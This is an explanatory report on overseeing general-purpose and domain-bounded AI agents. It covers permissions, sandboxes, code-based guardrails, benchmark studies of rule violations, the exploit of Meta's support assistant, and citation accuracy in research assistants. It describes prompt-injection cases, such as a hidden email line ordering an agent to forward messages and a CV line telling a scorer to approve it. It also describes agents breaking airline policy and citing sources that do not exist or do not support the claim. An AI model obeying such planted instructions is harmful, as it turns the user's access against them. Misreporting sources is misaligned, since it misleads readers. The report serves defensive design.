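# Governing general-purpose AI agents and domain-bounded AI tools

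## What an agent is made of and what it means to bound one

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through other software to complete a task. A chatbot answers a question with text, while an agent may first open files, run programs, search the web or send a message, deciding the order of those steps as it goes. A *bounded* agent is confined to one domain, such as changing airline bookings. A *general-purpose* agent has a web browser or a command line and is meant for an open-ended set of tasks, which can include almost anything a person can do at a computer. There are good reasons to expect bounded agents to be easier to oversee, but those reasons depend on how an agent works and don't hold in some configurations.

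### Five parts

For oversight purposes, an agent consists of a model, tools, memory, permissions and an objective. The model is the trained network that reads and produces text and selects each next step. Tools are functions the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, such as a calendar or an expense system. Engineers now use "tool" for a single function of this kind, though in the older debate over "tool AI" and agents it meant a whole AI system. Memory is the conversation so far and any notes the agent keeps from earlier sessions. It is part of the agent's *state*, which is everything that persists between steps or sessions and affects later actions, including files and open credentials. Permissions are the limits the surrounding system sets on what the agent can read, change or send, regardless of the model's output. The objective is the goal the agent receives,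 which may be a single request or a standing instruction, such as keeping an inbox in order.

Published accounts divide the agent up differently. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists a model, tools, an environment and a "harness", meaning the instructions and guardrails under which the model works. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) counts long-term memory as a separate part. Permissions should also be counted separately, because they work differently from instructions. In Anthropic's example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip, the harness might include an instruction never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation. As Kaptein and colleagues point out, such an instruction makes the forbidden act less likely, but it does not prevent it. A permission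 setting blocks the act even if the model attempts it. Users of Anthropic's apps can mark each action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked, so that Claude can read a calendar freely but needs approval to send an invitation.

### One task through the loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a small job through OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. Codex first puts this one-sentence request at the end of a much longer text, the prompt. The prompt also contains general instructions, a message on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder. It describes the available tools as well: a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search, and any tools the user has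 added, such as the weather service in Bolin's example.

The model reads all this and returns a request to call the shell with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The model cannot run the command itself, so Codex runs it, adds the file's text to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model can then use the README and request another command. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model returns an ordinary message instead of a tool call. In Bolin's example, the model uses that message to tell the user about a diagram of the client and the server, and the user replies that something is missing from it. That reply starts a new round, with everything from the first round still in the prompt.

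Because the surrounding software carries out every action, it can also block one. Before the software executes a request from the model, ordinary code can check the request against a rule or ask a person to decide.

The loop also explains why an agent's memory can be hard to inspect. Codex sends the whole conversation with each request, so the prompt is the agent's working memory during a task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its *context window*), so when the conversation exceeds a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted and opaque. Anyone who wants to reconstruct a long job afterwards will probably need a separate log.

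### Why the risk of one part depends on the others

None of the five parts carries a fixed amount of risk. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study of publicly available agent tools, Stein (2026) argues that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while the tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action. Agents in commercial use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and they could do so because they had tools for irreversible actions. An agent with the same faults but only tools for analysis could not delete a database itself, though it could still mislead its user.

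An agent's credentials matter as much as its tools. In one of Stein's examples, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user supplies the login, or through code execution if the user supplies an access token. Supplying the login changes the agent's *action space* (the set of actions it can take given its tools and permissions), even though the browser is the same program. It also changes the agent's *blast radius* (the most damage it could do with its access).

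Programmers ran into this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also collected usage statistics in a system folder, where the operators had given it permission to write. The same folder held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write in that folder.

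A *confused deputy* is a program that holds authority from two sources, here the user and the operators, and cannot keep them separate. According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators added the licence, and it became wrong without being changed. To catch the error beforehand, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy's remedy was to give the program *capabilities*, each of which both identifies one file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would then use the user's authority to write the user's file and its own to write the statistics.

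An agent built on a language model is also a deputy that can be misled, and this weakness is harder to fix. In *prompt injection*, an agent reads content with instructions hidden in it and follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an email in the inbox contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and the agent does so. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this with an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Engineers can stop that attack by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model receives the user's request, the README and the email as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and thinks that nobody may ever remove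 the weakness completely.

He presents this as a forecast, and researchers are working on defences. His advice does not depend on the forecast being certain. He recommends that designers assume an attacker may at some point steer the model, and ask what the worst outcome would be if that attacker had the agent's tools directly.

Giving an agent a narrow remit doesn't make it immune to hidden instructions, but it can limit the damage they do. David C's main example is a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it. If the system can only score CVs, a successful attack gets the candidate one undeserved interview. If the same model can also use the recruiter's mailbox, a hidden line could ask for the other candidates' files. Anthropic distinguishes between a more open environment, which gives attackers more places to plant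 instructions, and a larger set of tools, which gives them more to do once an instruction takes hold. Restricting either one helps, so it may be tolerable for an agent to read the open web if it can't change anything, or to change a great deal if it reads only trusted files, even when it would not be tolerable for one agent to read the open web and change a great deal.

### Two ways to set a boundary

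If training cannot reliably remove the model's weaknesses, another safeguard is to limit the agent's access. This can be done by following the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. An agent that summarises a calendar should be able to read the calendar but not send invitations. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They gave two main reasons for it, in a passage that Levchenko (2017) reproduced in *Principles* for a university course on computer security. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, and it reduces the number of programs to audit when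 a question of misuse comes up.

Another principle on the same page, *fail-safe defaults*, is that a system should list what it allows and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list usually stops a program from doing something it should, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed for years.

Applying least privilege requires knowing what the job is. An airline can work out once which functions its booking agent needs and withhold the rest. A general-purpose agent's job changes with every request. The smallest set of privileges that covers all its possible jobs includes almost everything, so the user or more software has to work out the smallest set for each request. This is probably the best reason to expect bounded agents to be easier to govern.

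A developer can bound an agent by giving it a fixed list of tools, but whether this works depends on which tools are on the list. Stein distinguishes *narrow-purpose tools*, such as a single ticket seller's search, which reach one constrained environment, from *general-purpose tools*, such as a web browser or a program that moves the mouse, which reach unconstrained ones. A single general-purpose tool can make the list ineffective. Kaptein and colleagues observe that an agent that can run code could write its own function for sending email and so bypass the email tool that its owners control. Narrow-purpose tools can also be harmful, since a tool that only sends cryptocurrency can cause an immediate and irreversible loss.

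Alternatively, the developer can leave the tools broad and restrict the environment they run in. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. An agent inside one may have a shell that accepts any command but can affect only a single project folder. However, a sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool but, according to Bolin, not tools that arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Those tools have to enforce their own limits. A user who adds an email tool through MCP to a well-sandboxed coding agent therefore gives it a way to act outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox settings stay the same.

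Researchers use different criteria to distinguish bounded agents from general-purpose ones. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, classify agents by the scope of their tasks and the breadth of their tools, which makes command-line agents such as Claude Code general-purpose. A classification based on environment would treat the same program as bounded if it were confined to one repository without a network connection. A finding about "general-purpose agents" may therefore concern software that other researchers would call bounded, so it helps to check what the agents in each study could access.

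### Four tasks of oversight

"Easier to oversee" covers at least four tasks: stating the rules in advance, checking whether the agent followed them, stopping or undoing an action, and saying who is responsible. An agent can be easy to oversee in one of these ways and hard to oversee in another.

Rules are most useful to an overseer when they are *verifiable*, meaning precise enough that a record of the agent's actions shows whether the agent followed them. Hong and colleagues give the example of a requirement that refunds above $50 need approval, which is verifiable, and an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe", which is not because the word is undefined. Verifiable rules are much easier to write for a fixed list of narrow tools, since someone can go through the tools one at a time and decide what limits each call should have. A browser allows endless possible actions, so no one can go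 through them all. A sandbox helps only partly, because it limits where an agent may act but doesn't specify what the agent should do there.

To check whether an agent follows the rules, an overseer needs its *path*, the sequence of steps it takes on one task, with the inputs and outputs of each. Kaptein and colleagues report paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands, and the same agent may take different paths on the same task, so an agent that passes a test run may still break a rule on the next run. Steps that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. For example, an agent might have permission to read a customer database and to send email outside the company. If it reads the database and then emails a report, it can send customer data outside the company. Ordinary access control allows both steps because it checks each one separately. The owner could withdraw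 one of the permissions, but then the agent could no longer do its job. Kaptein and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and no experiments, but the example is enough to show that this problem can occur. It can also occur with a bounded agent if its fixed list of tools includes both.

David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. He adds that attackers will probably need several attempts, so failed calls may reveal them early.

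One way to stop an agent is to require it to ask before every consequential action, but Anthropic finds that users sometimes tune the requests out when a job runs to dozens of actions. Kaptein and colleagues worry about reviewers who face too much context under time pressure, and they note that the violation may already lie in the steps before the request. Whether an action can be undone depends more on the tool than on the model. A developer who has kept the previous version of a file can restore it after a bad edit, but nobody can count on recalling an email once the recipient has read it. The actions of a bounded agent with one irreversible tool may therefore be harder to undo than those of a much broader agent whose tools keep the previous version of everything it changes.

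Hardy's first question after the loss of the billing file was "Who is to blame?", and he could not pin the blame on the code that wrote the output. The conventional answer is the *principal*, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. For agents, this can identify the wrong party. An agent that works through a user's accounts may leave that user's name in the records even when the instruction came from a stranger's email. A company that chose the model, tools and rules for its own booking agent has few others to blame. But when a user assembles an agent from one firm's model, another firm's software and a stranger's add-on tools, each of them made some of the choices that led to the result.

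The difficulty grows when agents delegate to one another. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank with an advisory agent and a trading agent on opposite sides of an information barrier. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then hands a task to the trading agent, whose reply may contain related information that the advisory agent should not hold alongside the deal data. Neither agent has broken its own rules. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for an auditable record that links source data to decisions and their effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. The bank could use this record to find the handoff where the barrier was breached, but it would still have to decide in advance which of its two teams is responsible.

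## Service agents with a fixed list of tools

A customer-service agent is the clearest case of a bounded agent. An airline's booking assistant, for example, has a short list of functions for looking up, booking, changing and cancelling tickets, and no browser or command line. If a fixed list of narrow tools makes rules easier to write and enforce, the effect should appear in agents like this. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for this effect in three linked studies. They searched for written rules in the tests that researchers use to measure agent safety, worked out which of those rules ordinary code could enforce, and then ran agents with and without that code.

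### Who writes the rules down

The tests are *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks with a scoring method that researchers use to compare agents. From papers posted between January 2022 and March 2026, Hong and colleagues selected 80 benchmarks that measure the safety or security of tool-using agents. Of these, 55 are for general-purpose agents and 25 for bounded agents, which they call "domain-specific".

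In 49 of the 80, the agent receives no safety or security rules at all. AgentHarm, for instance, scores an agent on whether it refuses to help forge a passport, but its instructions don't put safety ahead of obedience to the user. Another 19 benchmarks set only goals, such as declining to answer when a query asks for "private information", and leave "private" undefined. Only five give verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five are for domain-specific agents. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents does so. (Two of the remaining seven have verifiable rules for single tasks, and Hong and colleagues could not classify the other five.)

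Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to the limits on tasks and tools. However customers phrase a request, an airline's agent can do only a few things in response, so someone can write a rule for each in advance. This is plausible, but the count is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A score of zero out of 55 shows that nobody wrote such rules, not that nobody could. Some of these benchmarks exist to find out how a model behaves when nobody has told it what to do, and a written rule would spoil the test. Four of the five benchmarks with verifiable rules are also for customer service, so the contrast may be between customer service and everything else. The other 20 of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks are counted as having no such rules, though three of them were too unclear to classify and one has rules for a single task. A narrow domain therefore makes it possible to write the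 rules but doesn't ensure that anyone does. Hong and colleagues also concede that benchmarks may reflect what interests researchers more than what companies need, so a real airline may have much better rules than any of these.

One of the five, CAR-bench, tests a voice assistant for cars. If a tool's description starts with the label REQUIRES_CONFIRMATION, the agent must list the details of the action and get the user's explicit agreement before calling the tool. This rule works in the car because each tool does one thing. A developer could give the same rule to a general-purpose agent whose tools carried such labels, but a browser has one function for clicking, which can open a weather page or buy a plane ticket. If that function had the label, the agent would have to ask about every click, and without the label it would never have to ask.

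### A fresh policy for each task

One set of rules can't easily cover everything a general-purpose agent does, so an obvious alternative is to write new rules for each task. Hong and colleagues found an example in a benchmark for web agents, where the agent must ask permission before it clicks the "Create group" button. The rule is verifiable and suits the task of creating a group on GitLab, a site for hosting code, but it doesn't help with an unrelated task such as buying shoes.

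Someone would therefore have to write a policy for every request, and Hong and colleagues see either a model or the user doing this. If a model writes the policy, the safeguard depends on the same kind of fallible judgement it was supposed to replace. Users would have to state precisely, perhaps in a formal notation, what the agent may and may not do. Few people would do this, and for small jobs, writing the policy could take longer than the job itself.

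They argue this point without testing it, and there is some evidence that models draft rules quite well. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a trial in which a model read an airline's written policy and, in one pass, turned it into 16 prohibitions covering the six tools that can change a record. The prohibitions gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. But this model had a written policy to work from, and the airline would need only one such set of rules. An employee could find and correct the wrong verdict before any customer used the agent. A user who asks a general-purpose agent to plan a holiday usually has no written policy and nobody on hand to review the draft. The difficulty is therefore mostly in reviewing the rules, which a bounded agent's owner does once but a general-purpose agent's user would have to do for every request.

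### What ordinary code can check

For their second study, Hong and colleagues sorted rules by whether a program could enforce them without asking a model for its opinion. They considered six kinds of check, which they illustrate with an airline agent:

- *API validation* compares the details of a call with the company's records before the call runs. (An API is the set of functions one program offers to another.) Before a cancellation, for instance, code confirms that the ticket belongs to the customer.
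- *Schema constraints* reject any output from the model that is neither a well-formed call to a listed tool nor a message to the user.
- *User confirmation* has the software itself ask the customer to approve an action, instead of trusting the model to ask.
- *Response templates* replace the model's own account of what it did with fixed text, such as a standard cancellation summary.
- *Temporal logic* covers rules that depend on earlier steps, such as blocking every other tool until the customer has logged in.
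- *Information-flow control* tracks where data comes from and where it may go, for example to keep other passengers' details away from the agent.

Hong and colleagues applied these to three sets of rules. The first is the airline policy from τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark that also covers retail and telecom (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). An earlier version of Hong and colleagues' paper, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues), gives the breakdown. Of the airline policy's 120 sentences, 69 give information or make demands that the agent's behaviour can't meet. The other 51 are rules for the agent, and code can enforce 42 of them. Code can also enforce 17 of the 18 rules for the car assistant and 34 of the 57 for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records.

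In total, 93 of the 126 rules (74%) are enforceable. API validation alone can handle about two thirds of these. Adding schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates brings the total to 88, or 95%. The other five, all from the medical policy, need temporal logic or information-flow control, which take more work to build.

Simple checks work well here because most service-desk rules concern a single tool call and facts the company already holds, such as who owns a ticket or whether a plane has left, which code can look up. Tracking the flow of information matters more when an agent reads from one place and writes to another, but an agent confined to the airline's databases has few places to send what it reads.

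The 74% needs some care because the medical policy is synthetic. MedAgentBench had no safety rules, so Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write 50. They added 38 more from an automated hazard analysis, a method that starts from possible harms and works back to the requirements that would prevent them. The medical policy lowers the enforceable share, which would be 59 of 69, or about 86%, without it. A more serious worry is that benchmark designers have to score their benchmarks, which gives them a reason to prefer rules that are easy to check, and a hospital's or airline's real rulebook may be vaguer.

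Calling a rule "enforceable" is also a judgement about what code could do in principle. Hong and colleagues built checks for 23 of the 34 enforceable medical rules, and the benchmark already had a check for one more. The other ten required medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A clinician could supply it, but those rules go unenforced until one does.

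Four kinds of rule could not be enforced in code at all. The first concerns the agent's manner, such as staying neutral. The second forbids it to make things up, and the third sets an order for the conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's. The fourth looks precise but requires common sense to apply. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably tell what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could replace this rule with a cruder one that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can fully enforce the cruder rule, but a customer who writes "I'd like something back for the delay" gets nothing until they reply with that exact word.

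For rules like these, the paper recommends a second model that reviews the agent's behaviour. This is called a neural guardrail, while *symbolic* guardrails are made of ordinary code. A reviewing model can catch many invented claims but can miss some.

### Cancelling a flight that has already left

The airline's policy does not allow the agent to help with a cancellation once the passenger has flown any part of the trip. Suppose a customer flew the first leg on Monday and asks the agent on Tuesday to cancel and refund the whole booking.

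When the rule is only in the prompt, the model has to apply it. The model calls a lookup tool, the booking comes back with the first leg marked as flown, and the model should now refuse. But the prompt also contains the rest of the policy and the customer's account of a family emergency, and the model may request the cancellation anyway. The cancellation tool takes a ticket number and cancels the ticket. It does not look at whether anyone has flown. Hong and colleagues observed that agents in τ²-Bench can make exactly this mistake. The policy document even warns twice that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*

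If the check is inside the tool instead, the model can still make the same bad request after the same conversation, but the tool reads the status of the booking, finds the flown leg and returns an error that states the rule. The booking doesn't change. The error goes into the prompt, so the model can explain the refusal to the customer or try something that the policy allows. The check doesn't read the customer's story or the booking notes, so a moving story or an instruction hidden in the notes can't change its result.

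Some checks depend partly on the model. Hong and colleagues added a customer ID to the cancellation tool to verify that a ticket belongs to the person asking. The code compares this ID with the ticket owner's ID, but the model fills it in, so someone who persuades the model to enter the owner's ID can cancel another person's ticket. Taking the customer's identity from the login is safer.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a system like this for the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-Bench. Its checks use the company's database and a log of earlier events, and ignore claims made by the model or in text. A customer's approval covers one exact action and expires after one use. The rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and Sankar and colleagues proved that the program applies them as stated. The three domains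 together took 45 rules and 583 lines, short enough for a person to read.

### Violations and completed tasks

In their third study, Hong and colleagues ran the three benchmarks with and without checks, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. Another model played the user. The agent had the full policy in its prompt every time, so only the tools differed. In the runs without checks, the checking code only recorded the calls it would have blocked.

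Hong and colleagues added an extra condition for the medical benchmark. Originally, the agent has two general functions for sending web requests and composes each request itself. They also split these functions into eight tools, one for each kind of request, and then added checks to those tools. They also wrote medical tasks in which the user tries to talk the agent into breaking a rule, and ran a sample of 50.

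| Benchmark and model | Tools | Runs that broke an enforceable rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o (50 tasks) | No checks | 52% | 36% |
| | Checks | 0% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 (50 tasks) | No checks | 20% (10% unknown) | 68% |
| | Checks | 0% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 (100 tasks) | No checks | 21% | 59% |
| | Checks | 0% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 (300 tasks) | Two general tools | 39% (9.7% unknown) | 64% |
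| | Eight narrow tools | 23% (0.3% unknown) | 59% |
| | Eight narrow tools with checks | 0% | 67% |
| Medical, hostile user, GPT-5 (50 tasks) | Two general tools | 78% (4% unknown) | Not measured |
| | Eight narrow tools | 62% (4% unknown) | Not measured |
| | Eight narrow tools with checks | 0% | Not measured |

The zeros are guaranteed, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because the same code both counts violations and blocks them. CAR-bench provides better evidence because it has its own score for following the policy, based partly on a model's judgment. That score rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with the checks.

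In the medical runs without checks, replacing two general tools with eight narrow ones cut violations from 39% to 23%, with the same model and written policy. The agent also completed slightly fewer tasks. When the user was hostile, the agent with narrow tools still broke a rule in 62% of runs.

Task completion rose in every comparison when checks were added, but only the increases for the car assistant, and for the medical assistant when compared with eight unchecked tools, were too large to put down to chance. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, the increase was a single task. Hong and colleagues think the error messages help because the agent learns why a call failed and tries something else. The scoring method probably contributes too. τ²-Bench scores a task partly on the final state of the database, so an agent that makes a forbidden change tends to fail the task as well. Blocking the change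 then improves both the safety and task completion scores, so the two gains partly overlap.

The independent test by Sankar and colleagues found no such gain. They used five small models from the Qwen family, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without checks and 68.9% with checks that refused a call without giving a reason, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. When the refusal included the broken rule and a hint, they completed 70.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result without checks. It seems safest to conclude that well-explained checks do little harm to task completion, and not to count on an improvement.

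Sankar and colleagues also counted far fewer violations. When they replayed the unchecked runs, they found at least 33 forbidden calls that went through and changed something. These were spread over 28 of 1,390 runs, or about 2%, which is far below 52% or even 20%. The two studies used different models and domains, and they also counted violations differently. Hong and colleagues included any call that a check would have stopped, and they classed a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply the information that a check needed. Many of these violations may have done no harm, so the higher figures measure how often agents break rules rather than how often they cause damage.

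### How much a better model helps

On the airline tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut violating runs from 52% to 20% without any checks. The fall may be somewhat smaller, since five of GPT-5's 50 runs had an unknown outcome. The change also raised task completion from 36% to 68%, a much larger gain than the checks produced for either model. An airline that mostly wants its agent to complete tasks should therefore buy the better model first. That model may also be better at following the rules that code can't enforce, although the study didn't measure this.

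Other models get closer to full compliance than GPT-4o. Princeton's HAL leaderboard *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which ranks agents on an earlier version of the airline tasks, lists 11 agents with compliance scores from 0.78 to 0.99. The case for checks therefore has to rest on what a company can promise, even with a more compliant model. A failure rate of 1% still means ten failures in every thousand conversations, and attackers can look for them. A check on flown tickets takes a few lines of code and removes that failure, whichever model the airline uses. The airline has little reason to choose between a more compliant model and a check, since the two work together.

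### Missing rules and wrong rules

A check enforces whatever rule its author wrote, including a bad one. Sankar and colleagues had a model draft their rules and then corrected them by hand, and they say their proofs would not catch a mistake made at that stage. Two of their rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy, and these accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the system stopped. In a real shop, some of those stopped calls would mean that the agent refused customers something the shop's policy allowed.

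A second experiment let agents in seven domains read a customer's records but change nothing. The success rate of direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the harmful instruction into the conversation, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks involve changing something. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks needed no changes, success on them did not fall. Because the loss depends on the domain's tasks, someone has to understand those tasks before choosing this restriction.

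People who write rules also contradict themselves. Princeton's HAL, in *Benchmark*, the leaderboard's description of its airline test, keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. Among the reasons for dropping tasks, it lists answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights the policy forbids it to cancel. An agent that followed the policy would have lost marks. (Hong and colleagues used a separately corrected version of the tasks.)

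Checks on tools don't address harm in what the agent says. For example, a medical agent that can't alter a record can still tell a patient to ignore an allergy. In the customer-service and travel domains, attacks aimed at the text of the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of runs with Sankar and colleagues' system, compared with 41.0% without it.

All of this evidence comes from simulations. The best-documented failure of a deployed service agent in 2026 was at Meta, whose AI support assistant helped users recover locked Instagram accounts. Attackers asked it to link someone else's account to their own email address, and the system sent a password reset link to that address. This let them take over any account that didn't use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that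 Meta notified at least 20,225 people. According to internal documents described in The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), about 34,000 accounts were affected, and attackers breached 20,000 of them.

Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the AI tool "worked properly" and that a separate piece of code failed to compare the email address in the request with the one on the account. If so, the missing safeguard was a basic API validation check. A more cautious model might have refused some of the requests, but account security should not have depended on that.

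The assistant's narrow job did little to limit the damage, because a password reset gives access to everything in an account and the tool could reset almost anyone's password. The narrow job didn't lead to quick detection either. The attacks began around 17 April, and Meta identified the flaw on 31 May. The remedy was then straightforward. Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the reset links, and it is now reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms for the same kind of flaw.

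## A research search assistant as access is added

Meta's support assistant did its damage through one tool that could change something outside the assistant. The simplest research assistant has no such tool. It can only search a fixed collection of papers, read the results and write an answer with citations. Developers usually give it more access, and each addition changes what an overseer has to check.

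### A fixed collection of papers

*OpenScholar* (2024) describes a research assistant that retrieves passages relevant to a user's question from a large store of scientific papers, then uses a language model to write an answer from them with citations. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's general model GPT-4o often cited papers inaccurately or cited papers that didn't exist.

The assistant has only what Stein calls *perception tools*, which access and read data, and no *action tools*, which modify something outside the agent. This makes most of the overseer's work easy, because there are no actions to write rules about or undo. A user who distrusts an answer can discard it. If someone hides an instruction in one of the papers, the worst result is a distorted answer. A reader can also check an answer without seeing the steps the assistant took, by opening each cited paper and comparing it with the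 claim.

A distorted answer can still do serious harm, for instance if a doctor acts on it. The claim that this assistant is easy to oversee therefore depends on its citations and on whether anyone checks them.

### How often the citations hold up

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between citing a source that doesn't exist and citing one that doesn't support the claim. A fixed collection helps mainly with nonexistent sources, because software can check whether each reference is in the collection. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical literature assistant, but only 5 of 33 from ChatGPT-4o. Another 5 of ChatGPT-4o's references were invented, and most of the rest were vague mentions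 of guidelines.

General assistants can do better than that on short lists of references. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test in cardiology, found no invented references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh entry.

Measuring whether a source supports the claim is harder, and most of the evidence comes from *deep research* agents, which run many web searches and write a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems in August 2025. The study split each answer into statements and used a model to judge which sources supported each one. The cited source supported the statement for 79% of citations from GPT-5's deep research mode, 72% from YouChat's and 58% from Perplexity's. The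 model's judgments agreed only moderately with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.62), so small differences between systems mean little.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the page supported the claim for only 39% to 77% of citations, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page has learned little about whether the claim is correct.

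Newer models did not consistently do better in this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59% against 52% for Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Opus 4.5 at 77%, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. More searching didn't help. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls that two models could make, and accuracy fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations that support the claim | Claude Opus 4.6: citations that support the claim |
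|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system reached 65% for citation quality. The scoring rules probably explain part of the gap. Onweller and colleagues count a citation as a failure when the judge is uncertain, and they apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. The results vary too much to give a single error rate, but even 94% accuracy would leave a lot of checking. GPT-5's deep research answers averaged about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 citations per answer. At that accuracy, about a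 dozen would fail, and the reader would have to check them all to find which.

All of these systems searched the web, but an assistant limited to a fixed collection may have the same problem. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems, in which several agents search, take notes and pass them to an *orchestrator* that writes the report. They counted both unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as errors. Components that handled one document at a time made errors in about 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled. In one of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarised all the documents returned for a query made errors in 62%. Many of the errors seem to come from combining sources, which an assistant with a fixed collection also has to do. Confining the assistant to one paper at a time would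 probably help more than confining it to one field.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it excerpts from the sources instead of other agents' notes. Together, these changes produced a 5% increase in the share of claims that their citations supported, which is useful but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

A claim may be true even if its citation doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of claims in chat assistants' answers were supported by a source cited elsewhere in the answer, or by a search result the answer never cited. Claims with no support in any of these places were less factual. An overseer should therefore keep everything the assistant retrieved as well as the sources it cited.

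Checking each claim also can't reveal what the assistant left out. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists reviewed an AI-written survey of research on cross-education. They found miscited and uncited sentences. They also found that 52 of the 62 citations were to open-access sources, two of which were early versions that differed meaningfully from the published articles. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that, depending on the system, 55% to 95% of deep research answers to debate questions gave only one side. Every citation in a one-sided answer could be accurate, so noticing the omission takes someone who knows the subject or runs a separate search.

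### Adding the open web

A fixed collection goes out of date and leaves out most of what people write, so the obvious next step is to let the assistant browse the web. Once it can, anyone who can publish a web page can plant instructions for the model to read.

Browsing also sends information out, even when the assistant only reads pages, because it has to request each page from whoever runs the site. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool able to make such a request can also pass information to an attacker. At this stage there is little to steal apart from the user's question, but that question may be confidential, for example if a company is asking about a firm it plans to buy.

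Besides the citations, the overseer now has to check who wrote each source and which addresses the assistant contacted. A list of approved sites would keep out most planted text. A developer could stop the outgoing requests by having the assistant read stored copies of pages instead of live ones.

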